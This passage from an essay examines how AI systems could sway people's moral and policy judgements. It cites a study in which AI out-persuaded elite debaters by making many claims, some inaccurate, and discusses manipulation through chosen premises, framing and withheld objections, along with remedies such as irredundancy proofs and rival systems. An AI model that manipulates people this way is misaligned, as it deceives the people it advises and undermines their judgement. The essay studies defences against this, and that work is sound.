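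The choice of examples did affect one principle in the later study. Half the participants saw Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor, instead of Push. Afterwards, 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming one person face to face to save several was morally *better* than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Overall, there is strong evidence that presentation changes experts' judgements of cases, but mixed evidence that it changes their general principles.

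### How far AI systems can move people

A questionnaire only presents examples, but an AI system can also argue for its premises. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people selected for skill and paid to win. Their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

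| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

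The debaters voted on which statements everyone would argue for, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and they still trailed the AI systems by about four points.

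In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 points more.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and reply time (about 50 words and 90 seconds), they made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied.

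When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This fading would not protect a committee that voted on the afternoon of the conversation.

The experiments did not use formally checked arguments, and the participants were volunteers in paid online surveys. A proof assistant would also stop a system from winning with an invalid step. But it would not check the dozens of factual claims the system might make for a premise, and in these experiments the systems persuaded people through the number of such claims they made.

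A system could also choose a different wording for each reader, but the evidence is divided on whether that is more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a larger 2025 study in which personalisation had only small effects.

### Being able to do good philosophy, and doing it

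In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith separates two requirements. AI systems must be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection (Capability), and they must actually do it (Disposition). He says "would endorse" because he leaves open whether ethics has a single correct method. Even if it doesn't, people may still care a great deal that AI systems extend human moral ideas in ways people would recognise as their own.

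Carlsmith expects Capability to arrive eventually by default, since a system that surpasses people at everything will surpass them at this too. He therefore worries more about Disposition. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks superintelligent systems may be competent philosophers by default. Capability might even make the problem worse, because a system that understands which premises people would accept on reflection is also well placed to find premises they will accept without thinking them through.

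Good intentions would not remove the problem either. Carlsmith describes a system that knows people will give answer A if it presents a question one way and answer B if it presents it another way. It can't avoid this by asking people which presentation they prefer, because it would have to present that question in some way too. The adviser in the tax example is in the same position, because someone has to write either "reduction" or "surcharge", and an adviser who knows the effect of each word influences the answer whichever one they use. Carlsmith thinks that philosophers have not yet worked out which ways of influencing people count as manipulation, and that this could matter enormously once AI systems can predict people's reactions far better than other people can.

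A critic of an earlier essay in Carlsmith's series asked how anyone would find out whether a system trained to produce insights that people can check was missing many others, or whether the training had worked as intended. Defenders of the essay replied that, unless the system is deliberately withholding things, this is like asking it for a better model design. Developers can test the designs it suggests, even if they never learn about a better one. The comparison is less reassuring for ethics, because developers who miss a better design still have one that works, while people who never see the best objection to an argument may accept a false conclusion and think it well supported.

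Another participant suggested a lower standard, that the system be not much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. To test this, philosophers and the system could each list objections to the same argument, and judges could count how many of the philosophers' objections the system missed. The test would not show how the system behaves when nobody is comparing it with anyone, or which objections both it and the philosophers missed.

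### Proofs that no premise can be dropped

One remedy is to require a proof that no premise is redundant, or a reversal that derives a premise from the conclusion. Trying to prove that no premise is redundant would reveal unused ones, such as the axiom in Claude's proof about moral uncertainty. It would also reveal when one premise is enough for the conclusion without this being made explicit, as with the weighing premise in the argument about Lena's book.

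Anyone can get round the test, however, by rewriting the argument. Suppose a system wants people to accept that the state should ban private schools, and offers these premises:

1. Every child deserves a good education.
2. If every child deserves a good education, the state should ban private schools.

Suppose premise 1 is that every child deserves a good education, and premise 2 is that if every child deserves a good education, the state should ban private schools. The conclusion that the state should ban private schools needs both premises. But together they are logically equivalent to premise 1 and the bare assertion of the conclusion, and premise 1 was chosen only because people like it. Premise 2 even has a reversal, meaning that the conclusion implies it, because an "if" sentence is true whenever its second part is true. A rule that every premise must have a reversal would reject premise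 1, since the conclusion doesn't imply it. But the rule would also reject the mere-addition argument and almost every other argument in ethics.

Whoever chooses the premises can also split a doubtful claim into many small ones. The first of Arrhenius's theorems, for example, reached its conclusion in 98 small steps. If each step is a separate premise, the argument needs all of them, and a reader might be 99% sure of each. The uncertainties add up to 0.98, so the reader can be sure only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.02. The irredundancy proof would be correct, but it would not make the argument safer.

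### Every set of premises

A second remedy is to ask for every irredundant set of premises that implies the conclusion, so that a system can't show only the most attractive one. Without further restrictions, the list would never end, because any claim, such as "Every child deserves a good education", can be used to build another set like the one about private schools.

Fixing a stock of candidate premises first makes the task finite. With 20 candidates there are 1,048,576 combinations, and for simple arguments software can test them all and prove that its list is complete. This answers the critic's question about omissions within the stock. If the stock includes both the "reduction" and the "surcharge" wording, the list will too, and the software can mark them as equivalent. People can run the same search for the opposite conclusion. If the stock contradicts itself, the search will show which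 premises conflict.

Whoever writes the stock of candidate premises still has great influence, so opponents of the conclusion should be able to add to it. The list of irredundant sets may also be too long to read, since 20 candidates can yield as many as 184,756, and a person or system would then have to choose which to show first. For arguments with more complicated logic, no program can decide every case, so the software might have to stop searching without knowing whether it had found every set.

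### Rival systems

People could also assign one system to derive the opposite conclusion from premises the same person accepts. This is the best remedy for one-sided reporting. If a person's premises are consistent and imply a conclusion, nobody can validly derive the opposite from them. A rival system that succeeds has therefore proved that the person's premises conflict, and the proof holds whatever the rival's motives. In the tax example, a rival would show someone who had accepted set A that they also reject the second premise of set B, and they would have to reconsider.

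There is some evidence that seeing both wordings reduces their influence. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, each participant judged two scenarios, one describing people saved and the other describing deaths. The wording had less effect on answers to the second scenario than to the first. The participants may have been trying to be consistent, although they may also have been carrying over part of their first answer.

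A rival's failure proves little, because it may not have searched hard enough. If developers trained both systems on similar data, the two may miss the same objections. They may also argue for and against the premises in prose, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the system that makes more claims would have an advantage even if many were false. A human critic would be at a disadvantage against an AI system for the same reason. Holding both sides to the same short length should help, since a similar limit removed the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters. A committee could also test whether the order of the arguments affects its judgement by having half its members hear one side first and half the other, then comparing the premises each half accepts.

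### Restating the premises

People could also restate each premise in their own words before accepting it, which is the remedy most likely to catch a loaded definition. Someone who has to explain "exploit" without using the word will have to check how the argument defines it, and may then think of the surgeon. Restating also catches misreadings, such as taking "good for the person who lives it" to mean "what I would choose". The system could then translate the restatement into a formula and use the proof assistant to check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does not, the person accepted a different premise from the one the argument needs, and the formalisation gap would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The system could mistranslate the restatement or choose the reading that suited it, so a different system should do the translation.

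Restating does not address arguments that nobody presented. It may also fail to free people from the original wording, since someone who has just read about a "reduction" is likely to write about a reduction. In the later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider "different ways of describing the case" and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long over the disease and nuclear scenarios, but the wording affected their answers as much as it affected everyone else's. Restating in writing may work better, but the study did not test it.
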